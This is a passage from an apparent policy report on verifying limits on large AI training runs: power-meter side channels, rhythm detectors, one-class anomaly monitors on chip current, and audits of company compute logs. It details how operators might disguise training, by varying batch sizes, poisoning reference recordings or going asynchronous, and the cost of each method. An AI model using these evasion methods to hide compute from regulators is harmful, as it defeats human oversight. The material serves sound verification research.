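Gholipour and colleagues stress that rollouts use the same software as a commercial service but are "not ordinary serving", and two signs could help tell them apart. When all the chips must finish before the update starts, those with short answers sit idle until the longest answer is done. The system also has to send new weights to the chips that generate rollouts after each update, whereas a chatbot should rarely need them. The idle gaps are already becoming less common as developers run rollouts and updates in parallel to reduce them. The weight transfers are harder to avoid, since rollouts from an outdated model are less useful for training.

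Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their workloads. Their third-round disguises, which mixed training with inference, are the closest equivalent. A classifier that had never seen a disguise caught only 52 to 60 per cent of these, but the retrained classifier caught at least 87 per cent, even in families of disguise held out of its training data. This suggests that a classifier can learn to recognise mixed work if its training data contain enough examples. Testing this on reinforcement learning would still require recording real runs alongside commercial services of similar size and measuring how often the classifier confuses the two.

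## Power meters outside the operator's control

An operator that can forge the readings from its chips' counters would find it harder to falsify measurements of the electricity the chips draw. If the regulator clamps its own sensor around a power cable and seals it, the measurements do not pass through anything the operator controls.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes off-chip sensors of this kind as one of six layers of verification, alongside mechanisms on the chips and checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The sensors are mainly for when the operator itself is the suspect, since a cloud provider checking its customers already runs the meters.

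### A probe on one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested how much the power supply of a single chip reveals. They clamped a coil around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, so it registers fluctuations but not the steady level. They sampled its signal ten million times a second in five-second recordings.

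The 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers. Rahman and Tajdari recommend using two random forests in sequence. This design correctly classified 97 per cent of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, even though it was tested on language models absent from its own training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been correct 55 per cent of the time.

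The clearest sign of training, absent in inference, was a brief dip in the chip's power draw during the weight update. The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, so the chip draws less power.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals across the 17 models.

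| Kind of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on ordinary work only | Detected after training on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing light fine-tuning with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Light fine-tuning, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

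In light fine-tuning, the update filled only about 1 per cent of a five-second recording, so it hardly affects the classifier's features, which describe the whole recording. The extra rule instead searches for a single deep dip. Gargiulo and Kulp tuned the rule so that it caused no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings. On recordings they had not used for tuning, it added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate in one version of the classifier and 2.5 in another. These are large increases for a check that a regulator might repeat every few seconds.

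All four disguises slowed training. In the four models for which the paper gives figures, the operator lost between 28 and 69 per cent of its throughput. If those losses carried over to a run of 10^26 operations, finishing in ninety days would take between 53,000 and 124,000 H100s instead of 38,000. Breaking up the update caused the smallest loss, but the classifier detected this disguise every time.

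The experiment made detection easier in two ways. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, whereas an update in a very large run can last longer than five seconds. The inference recordings covered only models reading prompts, not generating answers, so nobody has yet tested this classifier on a chatbot writing text.

A slower instrument would work, since accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 38,000 readings a second. The bigger practical problem is the number of probes, because each one covers only one chip. A regulator could fit probes to a random sample of the chips in a building, but an operator who knew which chips had probes could keep prohibited work off them. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that the regulator would need continuous monitoring on site.

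### The rhythm of synchronous training

A single power meter on a building's supply would need far less access than meters on individual chips. It cannot distinguish dips in the power draw of individual chips, but a large training run produces a signal that is barely present in the power draw of a single chip.

Ordinary training is synchronous, so no chip starts the next step until all of them have pooled their results. Chips draw more power while they compute and less while they communicate. Because thousands of chips do this together, the whole building's power draw rises and falls, typically about once a second. A chatbot service should have no such rhythm, since requests of different lengths constantly join and leave the batch.

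The rhythmic swings in power during training are large enough to worry electricity companies. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip can go from near its maximum power to near idle within a training step. It warns that a single data centre's demand can swing by tens of megawatts. In the paper's recording of a real training job, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second.

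Engineers have also observed the rhythm from outside. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes power swings that Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, noticed at a data centre's substation after a power line failed. The swings looked like grid instability, but longer records showed that the load itself was cycling. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives the frequency as about 0.4 cycles a second. This is the best real-world evidence that someone outside the building can measure the rhythm of training. But the utility knew which site it was studying, and it did not test how often a site doing only inference would look the same.

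### Following the rhythm as it drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) builds a detector for this rhythm and tests it on simulated data. In the simulation, one large job takes 90 per cent of a site's AI computing power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs take the rest. The detector must decide whether the large job is inference, as the operator declared, or training.

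Real training runs speed up and slow down, so searching for a single fixed frequency doesn't work well. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating component or congested connection can delay the whole run for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a tracker that follows the frequency as it changes. It processes five minutes of readings as follows.

1. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
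2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It compares each frequency with the median for that frame, on a logarithmic scale. The result is the frequency's contrast.
4. It chooses one frequency per frame to form the path with the highest total contrast, after subtracting one point for every step up or down in frequency between neighbouring frames.
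5. It divides the total by the number of frames and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the decision cut-off, about 0.91 in the simulation.

The score is therefore:

score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Suppose the rhythm is 20 times as strong as the typical frequency in each frame, a contrast of about 3. The score is then about 3 if the rhythm stays at the same frequency, and about 2 if it moves one step in every frame, which is still far above the cut-off. In inference, strong fluctuations appear at unrelated frequencies from frame to frame, and the penalty stops the path from jumping between them. One inference example in the paper scored 0.73. The algorithm that finds the best path comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where the signal also drifts.

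With the cut-off set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per five-minute window, the tracker detected every training window under moderate drift and 96 per cent under extreme drift. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift.

The meter can be simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would nearly erase a once-a-second rhythm by combining its high and low phases, and it cut detection to 32 per cent in the simulation. The equipment between the chips and the meter also must not strongly suppress the rhythm's frequency. Utilities' instruments are fast enough. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) used grid measurements taken 30 times a second at a 100-megawatt AI training site.

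### Accumulating evidence over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window, a lawful site would set off about three alarms a day, and a regulator watching 100 such sites would face nearly 300. Raising the cut-off would reduce that number but miss more of the runs that operators are trying to hide.

Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows into one running total. They first turn each window's score into a p-value, roughly the share of windows from lawful work that score at least as high. They then convert the p-value into a multiplier:

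e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

| p-value | Multiplier e |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0002 | 35 |

The total starts at 1, each window multiplies it by that window's e, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e of 5, so five such windows in a row would trigger the alarm after 25 minutes (5⁵ = 3,125), whereas four would bring the total to only 625. A run with an obvious rhythm could trigger it in ten minutes, because the strongest possible score multiplies the total by 35, and two such windows bring it to 1,225.

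The calculation works like a bet that the operator is breaking the rules. At a lawful site, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the payoff per unit staked, 1/(2√p), averages exactly 1. The bet is therefore fair, and a stake of 1 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the regulator watches. This limit assumes that the windows are independent and that lawful work at the site resembles the lawful work used to set the p-values. In 2,000 simulated days of lawful work, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the limit.

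In these tests, the prohibited run was already under way when monitoring began. A run that starts later would take longer to detect, because each ordinary lawful window usually lowers the total. After one lawful day, the total would typically be so low that a run scoring p = 0.01 in every window would need more than three hours to trigger the alarm. After a lawful month, it would need more than three days. The regulator could restart the test every morning, but each restart would carry a new one-in-1,000 risk of a false alarm at each lawful site. Across 100 such sites, that is about one false alarm every ten days.

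### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of changing a training run's schedule to hide its rhythm. Seven of them each hid at most a quarter of the windows. The most effective setting of these seven left the chips idle so often that training took 159 per cent longer. The eighth, varying the amount of work in each training step, hid more than half the windows. Kimpson and colleagues simulated two forms of it for 200 days each.

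| | Costlier form | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|
| Single windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing needed | 267% | 93% |

Neither form slows the chips, but both make the training less effective, because steps of very uneven size waste computing power. A step based on twice as much text is not twice as useful. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard approximation in which the progress from one step is B ÷ (B + N), where B is the batch size and N depends on the model and its data. In their experiment, N was about 14, so doubling the batch from 8 to 16 doubles the computing but raises progress by only 47 per cent, from 0.36 to 0.53.

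The figures for extra computing come from real training of a model with only 30 million weights. When the researchers adjusted the training settings to suit the form that needed less computing, the extra computing for that form fell from 93 to 81 per cent. They do not know whether the figure would be similar for a frontier model, or whether an operator could find a training schedule that needs less.

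If the 93 per cent did apply to a run of 10^26 operations, the operator would need about 73,000 H100s for ninety days instead of 38,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra chips would cost around $150 million, in return for a 13 per cent chance of getting through the first day unnoticed. That should deter most companies, but it might not deter a government, or a developer that expected a ban to leave it without competitors. The extra chips would also make the run easier to find through purchase records or a compute threshold.

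Watching for longer would not raise the detection rate much above 87 per cent. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would probably never have caught them. Detection depended heavily on the speed of the rhythm, which the simulation chose at random. An operator that could choose the speed deliberately might evade detection more often.

### Training without a steady rhythm

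The tracker only works on synchronous training, and methods such as the one Douillard and colleagues tested already make training less synchronous. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to explore asynchronous training because it would reduce strain on the grid, but note that it has had drawbacks in accuracy. If those drawbacks shrink, an operator could evade the tracker with much less than 93 per cent extra computing. Kimpson and colleagues exclude fully asynchronous training from their main tests. In a side experiment with a run whose rhythm drifted and slipped, three other detection methods caught between 47 and 100 per cent of windows.

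Some synchronous runs would also have rhythms too slow for the tracker's search range, which stops at just over three seconds per cycle. Choukse and colleagues report cycles lasting tens of seconds in large jobs, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range that includes cycles as long as 20 seconds. A regulator could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. Reinforcement learning would be harder to cover because a single step can last minutes and consist mostly of inference, as in the Cantonese project. The simulation did not include reinforcement learning.

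Grid rules may weaken the signal even at sites where nobody is hiding anything. IESO's *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario Power System* (2026) limit regular power swings to 0.25 per cent of a site's rated power in either direction, or 2.5 megawatts if that is less, unless the grid operator has assessed the site's load in advance. Without that assessment, a 100-megawatt site could swing by only 0.25 megawatts each way. Cheerla and Yogarathnam write that Southern Company, an American utility, also caps swings in the frequency range of AI training.

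Operators can meet such limits with batteries or other energy stores that charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. The regulator could not then treat a flat reading as evidence of inference, or smoothing equipment as evidence of concealment. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a store large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest measuring power between the store and the chips, or at the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

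Placing the meter is simple if the energy storage serves a whole building. But Choukse and colleagues consider the server rack the best place for storage, and *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built for a single rack. If racks with built-in storage become normal, the regulator will need meters inside them and will lose the main advantage of measuring at the building's supply.

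The Ontario rules may also help regulators, because they require large sites to monitor power continuously, in enough detail to analyse these swings, and to give the grid operator the data on request. The site owns the equipment, so a regulator would still have to seal it or install its own.

### Permitted work with the same rhythm

Other computing work can repeat as regularly as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a chip's power controller switching back and forth. Three classifiers that combined the power readings in different ways each labelled at least 97 per cent of the windows from these loads as training. Processing a large backlog of documents could repeat in a similar way.

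Accumulating the evidence makes this problem worse. The test rarely raises a false alarm when high scores from lawful work are scattered, but a lawful job with a steady rhythm produces high scores all day and is almost certain to trigger the alarm. The regulator could reduce the risk by basing the p-values on recordings of each site's normal work, although inspectors would first have to confirm that nobody was training there when the recordings were made.

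Interference from power controllers may matter less at large sites than the experiment suggests. The controllers on separate chips are not synchronised, so their combined signal should grow only with the square root of the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, it would be about 100 times as strong as with one, while the periodic signal from a synchronised training run would be 10,000 times as strong.

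Even a better meter could not distinguish between two jobs that draw power in exactly the same pattern. An alarm therefore justifies questioning the operator or inspecting the site, but it does not prove that training took place.

These results all come from simulated readings. The training part of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which bases its figures on published measurements because data from real facilities were not public. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real service, so the false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. Dominion's measurements support the basic idea, because the training site had rhythms of 0.4 and 0.8 cycles a second, both within the tracker's range. But Mishra and colleagues found that the pattern at such sites can change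 completely every few days, whereas each simulated run kept the same average rhythm all day.

A rhythm also does not show how large a run is. If a site is allowed to train below a compute threshold, the tracker will detect the permitted runs too, and total power use is weak evidence of their size. In their other paper on power readings, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, readings from an A100 could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to about 6 per cent with the most favourable additional information, such as the chance to rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

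## Checking a declaration against the current a chip draws

A classifier trained to recognise AI training may miss a run disguised in a way that its example recordings don't include. If the operator has to declare what each chip does, a regulator can run a narrower test of whether the chip behaves as it does when running the declared work. Scher and Thiergart suggested this check in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors record the chip's current while they can confirm that it is running the declared work, and later flag any readings that do not match.

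Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried checking declarations against current measured by a sensor outside the chip, apparently for the first time. The check makes training harder to hide because hidden training has to resemble the declared work, not just differ from ordinary training. Training disguised as video rendering might get past a classifier, but it would still raise an alarm on a chip declared to be serving a chatbot.

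Looking for anything unusual often works badly in computer security. *Mind the Gap* (2020) summarises a critique by the researchers Sommer and Paxson that normal network traffic varies enormously and machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences. Kimpson argues that an agreement can avoid part of this problem by requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload is a departure by definition. The regulator then needs a complete and up-to-date set of recordings.

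### A model of permitted work

Kimpson uses a one-class model, which is built from examples of a single category, in this case permitted work. The software splits the current readings into five-second windows and describes each with 25 features that capture the shape of the current over time but not its overall level.

The model is an isolation forest of 500 decision trees. To build each tree, the software repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the windows of declared work at a random value of that feature, until the windows are separated. *Malicious Overtones* (2019), which used the method to look for data theft, explains that unusual points take fewer splits to isolate than normal ones. A new window therefore gets a high score if it reaches the end of its branch after only a few splits.

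The score measures how much a window differs from the declared work, whatever the reason. A disguise nobody has thought of can score as high as undisguised training, so the regulator can build the model without examples of either.

Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the decision cut-off at the score that 5 per cent of their windows exceed. In continuous monitoring, the software scores a new, overlapping window every second. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the cut-off, and ends the alarm after five consecutive windows at or below it.

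### Results on one chip

Kimpson clamped a probe similar to Gargiulo and Kulp's to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and idling. The prohibited activity was training, undisguised or concealed in one of five ways. Two of these mixed training with inference, by alternating them or running them side by side, and the other three changed the timing or power use of the training.

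The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training. On a separate test day, Kimpson also hid episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording had not cut short. For 47 of them, an alarm was already on at the start, probably left over from the previous episode. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

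The margin was narrow, however. The cut-off was 0.629, and the concealed run closest to declared work had windows that scored as low as 0.658. Resampling the recordings used to set the cut-off moved it as high as 0.641. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector, and a determined operator might close a gap this small. The experiment also left out light fine-tuning mixed with inference, the case where both earlier classifiers did worst.

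Much of the benefit seems to come from recording declared work on the monitored chip. A classifier that Kimpson trained on that chip did nearly as well as the one-class model. Classifiers rebuilt from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings were less reliable. One trained on disguises did not flag text generation and detected all three runs in which training ran beside inference, but it labelled every window of prompt reading as training. Another, trained without disguises, flagged only 2.4 per cent of prompt reading but missed one of the three runs completely.

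### From one chip to 10,000

One alarm every 8.8 hours would be manageable for a single chip, but 10,000 chips monitored individually at that rate would raise about 27,000 alarms a day (10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8). That is about 19 a minute, far more than any team of inspectors could investigate.

A rate based on one alarm is also very uncertain. If false alarms occur independently, a count of one gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for the true average number of alarms over the same period. 10,000 chips could therefore produce anywhere from 700 to 150,000 false alarms a day.

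Even that range mostly describes idle chips, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm came. The monitor recorded only 28 minutes of declared text generation on the test day, and no prompt reading. It raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, so Kimpson estimates with 95 per cent confidence that the alarm rate during text generation is below 6.3 an hour. At that upper limit, 10,000 busy chips would raise 1.5 million alarms a day. Inspectors would need much longer recordings of busy chips before they could plan around these figures.

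Large runs use many chips, so a regulator could act only when many chips are in alarm together. Kimpson's figures imply that the one false alarm lasted at most about 15 seconds. If every false alarm lasts that long, about five of the 10,000 chips would be giving a false alarm at any moment, or about 26 at the highest rate in the range above. Random errors would almost never trigger a rule that required 100 chips to be in alarm at once.

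The rule would miss very little prohibited training. If an operator kept fewer than 100 chips training at any moment, and each ran at 34 per cent of an H100's published speed, it could complete about 2.6 × 10^23 operations in ninety days, however it rotated the work among its chips. That is less than 1/300 of a 10^26 threshold. The regulator would still need to count alarms across all of an operator's sites, because fifty sites with just under 100 chips training at each could together exceed 10^25 operations.

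Pooling alarms does not help when something affects all the chips at once, such as a new version of the operator's software. Pooling also requires a probe and suitable recordings for every monitored chip. Manufacturing differences and power management can make nominally identical chips behave differently, which Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) studied across five large computing centres in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*. Kimpson used the same chip for the recordings and the tests, so it is unknown whether recordings from one H200 would work for another. Ignoring the overall level of the current may help recordings work across chips.

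If every chip needed its own recordings, making them would take little computing time. Kimpson used about 1.4 hours of declared work. Repeating that on 10,000 chips would take 14,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1 per cent of what those chips could supply in ninety days. Supervising the recordings would be a much larger task.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

The reference consists of the recordings used to build the model and those used to set the cut-off. Kimpson tested what happens when either set is incomplete.

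| What the reference contains | Training run beside inference | The 188 hidden episodes | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work | All windows flagged | All detected | One alarm, while idle |
| Text generation only | All windows flagged | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation in the model, text generation and idle in the cut-off recordings | No windows flagged | All missed | No alarms |

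When the reference contains no idle time, the monitor sounds an alarm almost constantly while the chip is idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless in this state, but inspectors can see that something is wrong and record what the reference is missing.

A silent failure is more dangerous because the monitor appears to work. In the last row of the table, idle windows scored high because the model had not been trained on any. They raised the cut-off to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training. Inspectors could cause this by an honest mistake.

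An operator could also cause a silent failure by training during the recording used to set the cut-off. The cut-off is the score that 5 per cent of the recorded windows exceed, so if about 5 per cent of them contain training, it rises to the scores that training produces. In Kimpson's test, about 90 seconds of training in half an hour of recordings was enough to hide one of the concealed runs completely. Adding training to the recordings used to build the model has a similar effect because training then scores as normal. The monitor no longer flagged full fine-tuning when training made up 7 per cent of those recordings, but training had to make up about 60 per cent to hide the run beside inference.

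Inspectors can look for silent failures by running some training themselves and checking that the monitor flags it. A working monitor flagged all the windows of ordinary training, while the one in the last row flagged 0.17 per cent. But this test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training in the cut-off recordings, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training. The test has to use training that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training would. The regulator therefore needs examples of disguised training to test the monitor, even if it does not need them to build it.

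### Supervising and renewing the recordings

The operator cannot be left to take the reference readings alone. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are running it, and take the readings themselves. They acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to be sure that the code they see is the code running on the chips.

Companies and governments would be reluctant to let outsiders see such valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site for a time with limited communication home, since the secrets might be out of date within months or a couple of years. The inspectors would not need to see sensitive prompts, because a model answering questions about sports should load the chips in much the same way as one answering questions about cybersecurity.

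*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an alternative in which the verifier runs the declared workloads on its own secure cluster. That would stop the operator from hiding training in the recordings. But readings from one set of chips would have to be valid for another, and the verifier would have to be sure that nobody had built a backdoor into its hardware.

One visit is probably not enough to record a reliable reference. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of a single text-generation run. On average, they flagged 11 per cent of the windows from the rest of that run and 29 per cent of those from other days. The full reference, recorded over several days, flagged 5 of 850 text-generation windows across five days. Idle readings were less stable, with 0.1 per cent flagged one day and 9 per cent the next.

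Nobody has measured how long a reference stays valid beyond those five days. Inspectors would have to renew it whenever the declared work changed significantly, and repeat some recordings in between to find out how quickly the readings drift.

### What an alarm proves

An alarm shows that the chip probably did something its operator had not declared, but not that it was training. A higher score does not make training more likely. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, with scores in the same range as training. The monitor also flagged a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them, so it trained no model.

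Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors follow up an anomaly even though the operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its plan. If the law requires operators to declare all their work, the departure may itself be an offence, though a much less serious one than a prohibited training run.

The absence of alarms does not prove compliance either. In their study of hidden computing, Kimpson and colleagues note that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Someone has to check this separately, for instance by rerunning part of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that an operator might be able to fit a workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual pattern of power use.

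### Changes to models and software

"Serving a chatbot" is too vague a declaration for this check because it covers two activities that draw current differently. Reading prompts mainly uses a chip's arithmetic units, while generating text depends more on the speed of its memory. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged all the prompt reading. A single model can cover several declared activities, but the reference has to include each one.

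It is still unclear how much more detail the declaration needs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a named 70-billion-weight model, in an 8-bit format, on a cluster of 128 H100s. They do not know whether the same model on 16 chips would need its own recording. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power readings, suggests that some details matter more than others. Splitting a model across two chips shortened a repeating pattern in its power use from 6.9 seconds to 4.2, and splitting it across four shortened the pattern to 2.8. Storing some of the model's working data in an 8-bit format did not change the pattern.

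Honest customers change these details all the time, often to save money. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) found that a different number format, better serving software and regularly spaced requests cut the energy per request about a hundredfold for the same model. Kimpson's features don't depend on the overall level of the current, but a change that large would probably also change the shape of the current.

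*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar problem in a parking service. After a software update, steady processor use began swinging between idle and full load, and the monitoring system raised an alarm about ten minutes later. The system is designed to recommend retraining its model when this happens. A regulator could not safely retrain a monitor on unsupervised readings, because if they included a hidden AI training run, the monitor would accept such runs from then on.

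A software update that reached thousands of chips on the same night would also trigger a rule that required 100 chips to be in alarm at once. If inspectors accepted "we changed the software" as an explanation, an operator could use any update as cover for a training run. It would be better if the operator announced the change and installed it on a few chips first, so that inspectors could record the new version before it spread to the rest.

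This could still take a lot of work. Suppose an operator serves ten models and changes the software for each once a month. Inspectors would need 120 new recordings a year, and if each recording requires sessions on three different days, they would have to supervise 360 sessions. A ban on large training runs would reduce the number of new models, but operators would still improve their software and fine-tune existing models. The check therefore suits a large inference site that runs a few models for months better than a cloud provider whose customers start unfamiliar jobs every hour.

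## Auditing companies' own compute records and investigating doubtful cases

A cloud provider that suspects a customer can check the customer's explanation against its own records. A company that trains models in its own data centres has no independent provider to do this. A close partnership causes a similar problem, because a provider that earns billions of dollars from one developer would lose a lot by reporting it. In either case, someone outside the companies involved has to investigate any alarm and will need the companies' records to do so.

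Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 that AI companies keep detailed records of their computing and open them to independent auditors. They want to limit the share of computing that goes into making models more capable, for instance to 15 per cent. The same records could support a ban on large training runs.

### What the log contains

Each company would keep a database that accounts for all the chip-hours it uses. Every entry would give the type of chip, the hours and the period, plus details that depend on the type of work.

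| Type of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development, including training | Owner, code, datasets, other jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, number of tokens, whether the data feed into training |
| Internal inference | Internal account, model, number of tokens, whether the data feed into training, any AI research jobs it launched |
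| Monitoring for misuse | Owner, model, number of tokens, the work it monitors |

For the three kinds of inference, the log would also include transcripts, unless the company has promised a customer not to keep them.

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 82 million H100-hours at 34 per cent of the chip's published speed, so an auditor could hardly miss it in an accurate log. For a reinforcement learning run, the auditor could also see from the log that the chips generating rollouts and the chips updating the weights belonged to the same run.

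*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, calls for evidence about individual workloads because totals, such as the share of computing used for training, show little about whether a company is following specific rules.

The company would convert its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much of its capacity was idle. AI and human reviewers would then decide which work improved capabilities, a category that Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define precisely. A ban on large training runs needs a simpler distinction, but someone still has to decide which operations count towards a run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists this decision among the main difficulties in designing a standard that companies cannot easily game.

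The company would publish the results regularly, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of the computing, customers 19 per cent and idle chips 7 per cent. The report would also include an estimate of its error rate and a list of any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where false statements have legal consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law. This could partly close SB 53's gap on false operation counts, because the law prohibits large developers from lying about whether they follow their frameworks.

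### What the auditor has to rule out

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit into two tasks. The auditor has to check that the compute it can see matches the company's account, and that the company is not using other compute hidden from the auditor.

The first task can begin with checking that the log accounts for all of the company's chip-hours. A company with 500,000 H100s has 168 million chip-hours in two weeks. If it left out a secret run on 38,000 chips, nearly 13 million would be missing. To avoid that gap, the company would have to record the run as something else. If it recorded the chips as idle, power meter readings could show that they were in use.

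Auditors cannot use arithmetic to find chips that the company never listed, so the second task requires purchase records, inspections or people who know about the chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the group that also published Dean and Larsen's proposal, recommends giving auditors the same access as privileged employees. It suggests that interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

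Dean and Larsen worry most about two kinds of evasion: using computing outside the company and misclassifying capabilities research. They point out that neither requires an explicit lie, because people whose work is judged by a number tend to find ways to improve it. They would therefore make each company state explicitly that it is doing neither. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from their own leadership.

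The AI Futures Project warns that outside computing could also undermine a training ban, because another company could generate training data or rollouts and send them to the developer. It suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from others or train on data from their own customers.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. This figure is a forecast for a system that companies have not yet built, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

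An error of 6 per cent may be acceptable for a cap on capabilities research. If the error is 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15 per cent for this research might really have used 21 per cent. The same error would be too large for a ban on big training runs. In a company with 640,000 H100s, 6 per cent is about 38,000 chips, enough to complete 10^26 operations in ninety days. If the limit were 10^25 operations, a company with 64,000 H100s could hide a prohibited run within the error.

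### How many random checks are enough

An auditor cannot examine millions of log entries, but it can check a random sample. Suppose a company uses a share f of its chips for prohibited work. One random check misses that work with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. Therefore:

chance of finding the violation = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of chips in violation | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
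|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as effective in a company with ten million chips as in one with 100,000, if the training run uses the same share of them. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger company's chips. A run on 38,000 chips uses 38 per cent of a stock of 100,000, and seven checks would have a better than 95 per cent chance of finding it. In a stock of 3.8 million it uses only 1 per cent, so the auditor would need about 300 checks.

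The auditor should sample by chip-hours rather than by log entries, because a huge training run might be a single entry among millions of conversations. Dean and Larsen apply this principle on a small scale. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a mislabelled project used a tenth of the computing in this category, it would have a 96 per cent chance of appearing in a report. If it used a hundredth, the chance would be 26 per cent for a single report, or 84 per cent over six reports in three months.

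Auditors must also recognise a suspicious project when they check it, and a short description by the company may not be enough. If they recognise a violation only half the time, they need about twice as many checks for the same chance of catching one. A few thorough checks can therefore be more useful than many superficial ones.

### Questions, records and attestation

Random audits, classifiers and current sensors like the one Kimpson tested all produce doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues did not specify how to follow up on these cases, but it makes sense to start with the steps that disturb an honest customer least.

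The investigator can start by asking what changed and requesting a new declaration. This takes very little effort, and a software update or a postponed launch may explain the alarm.

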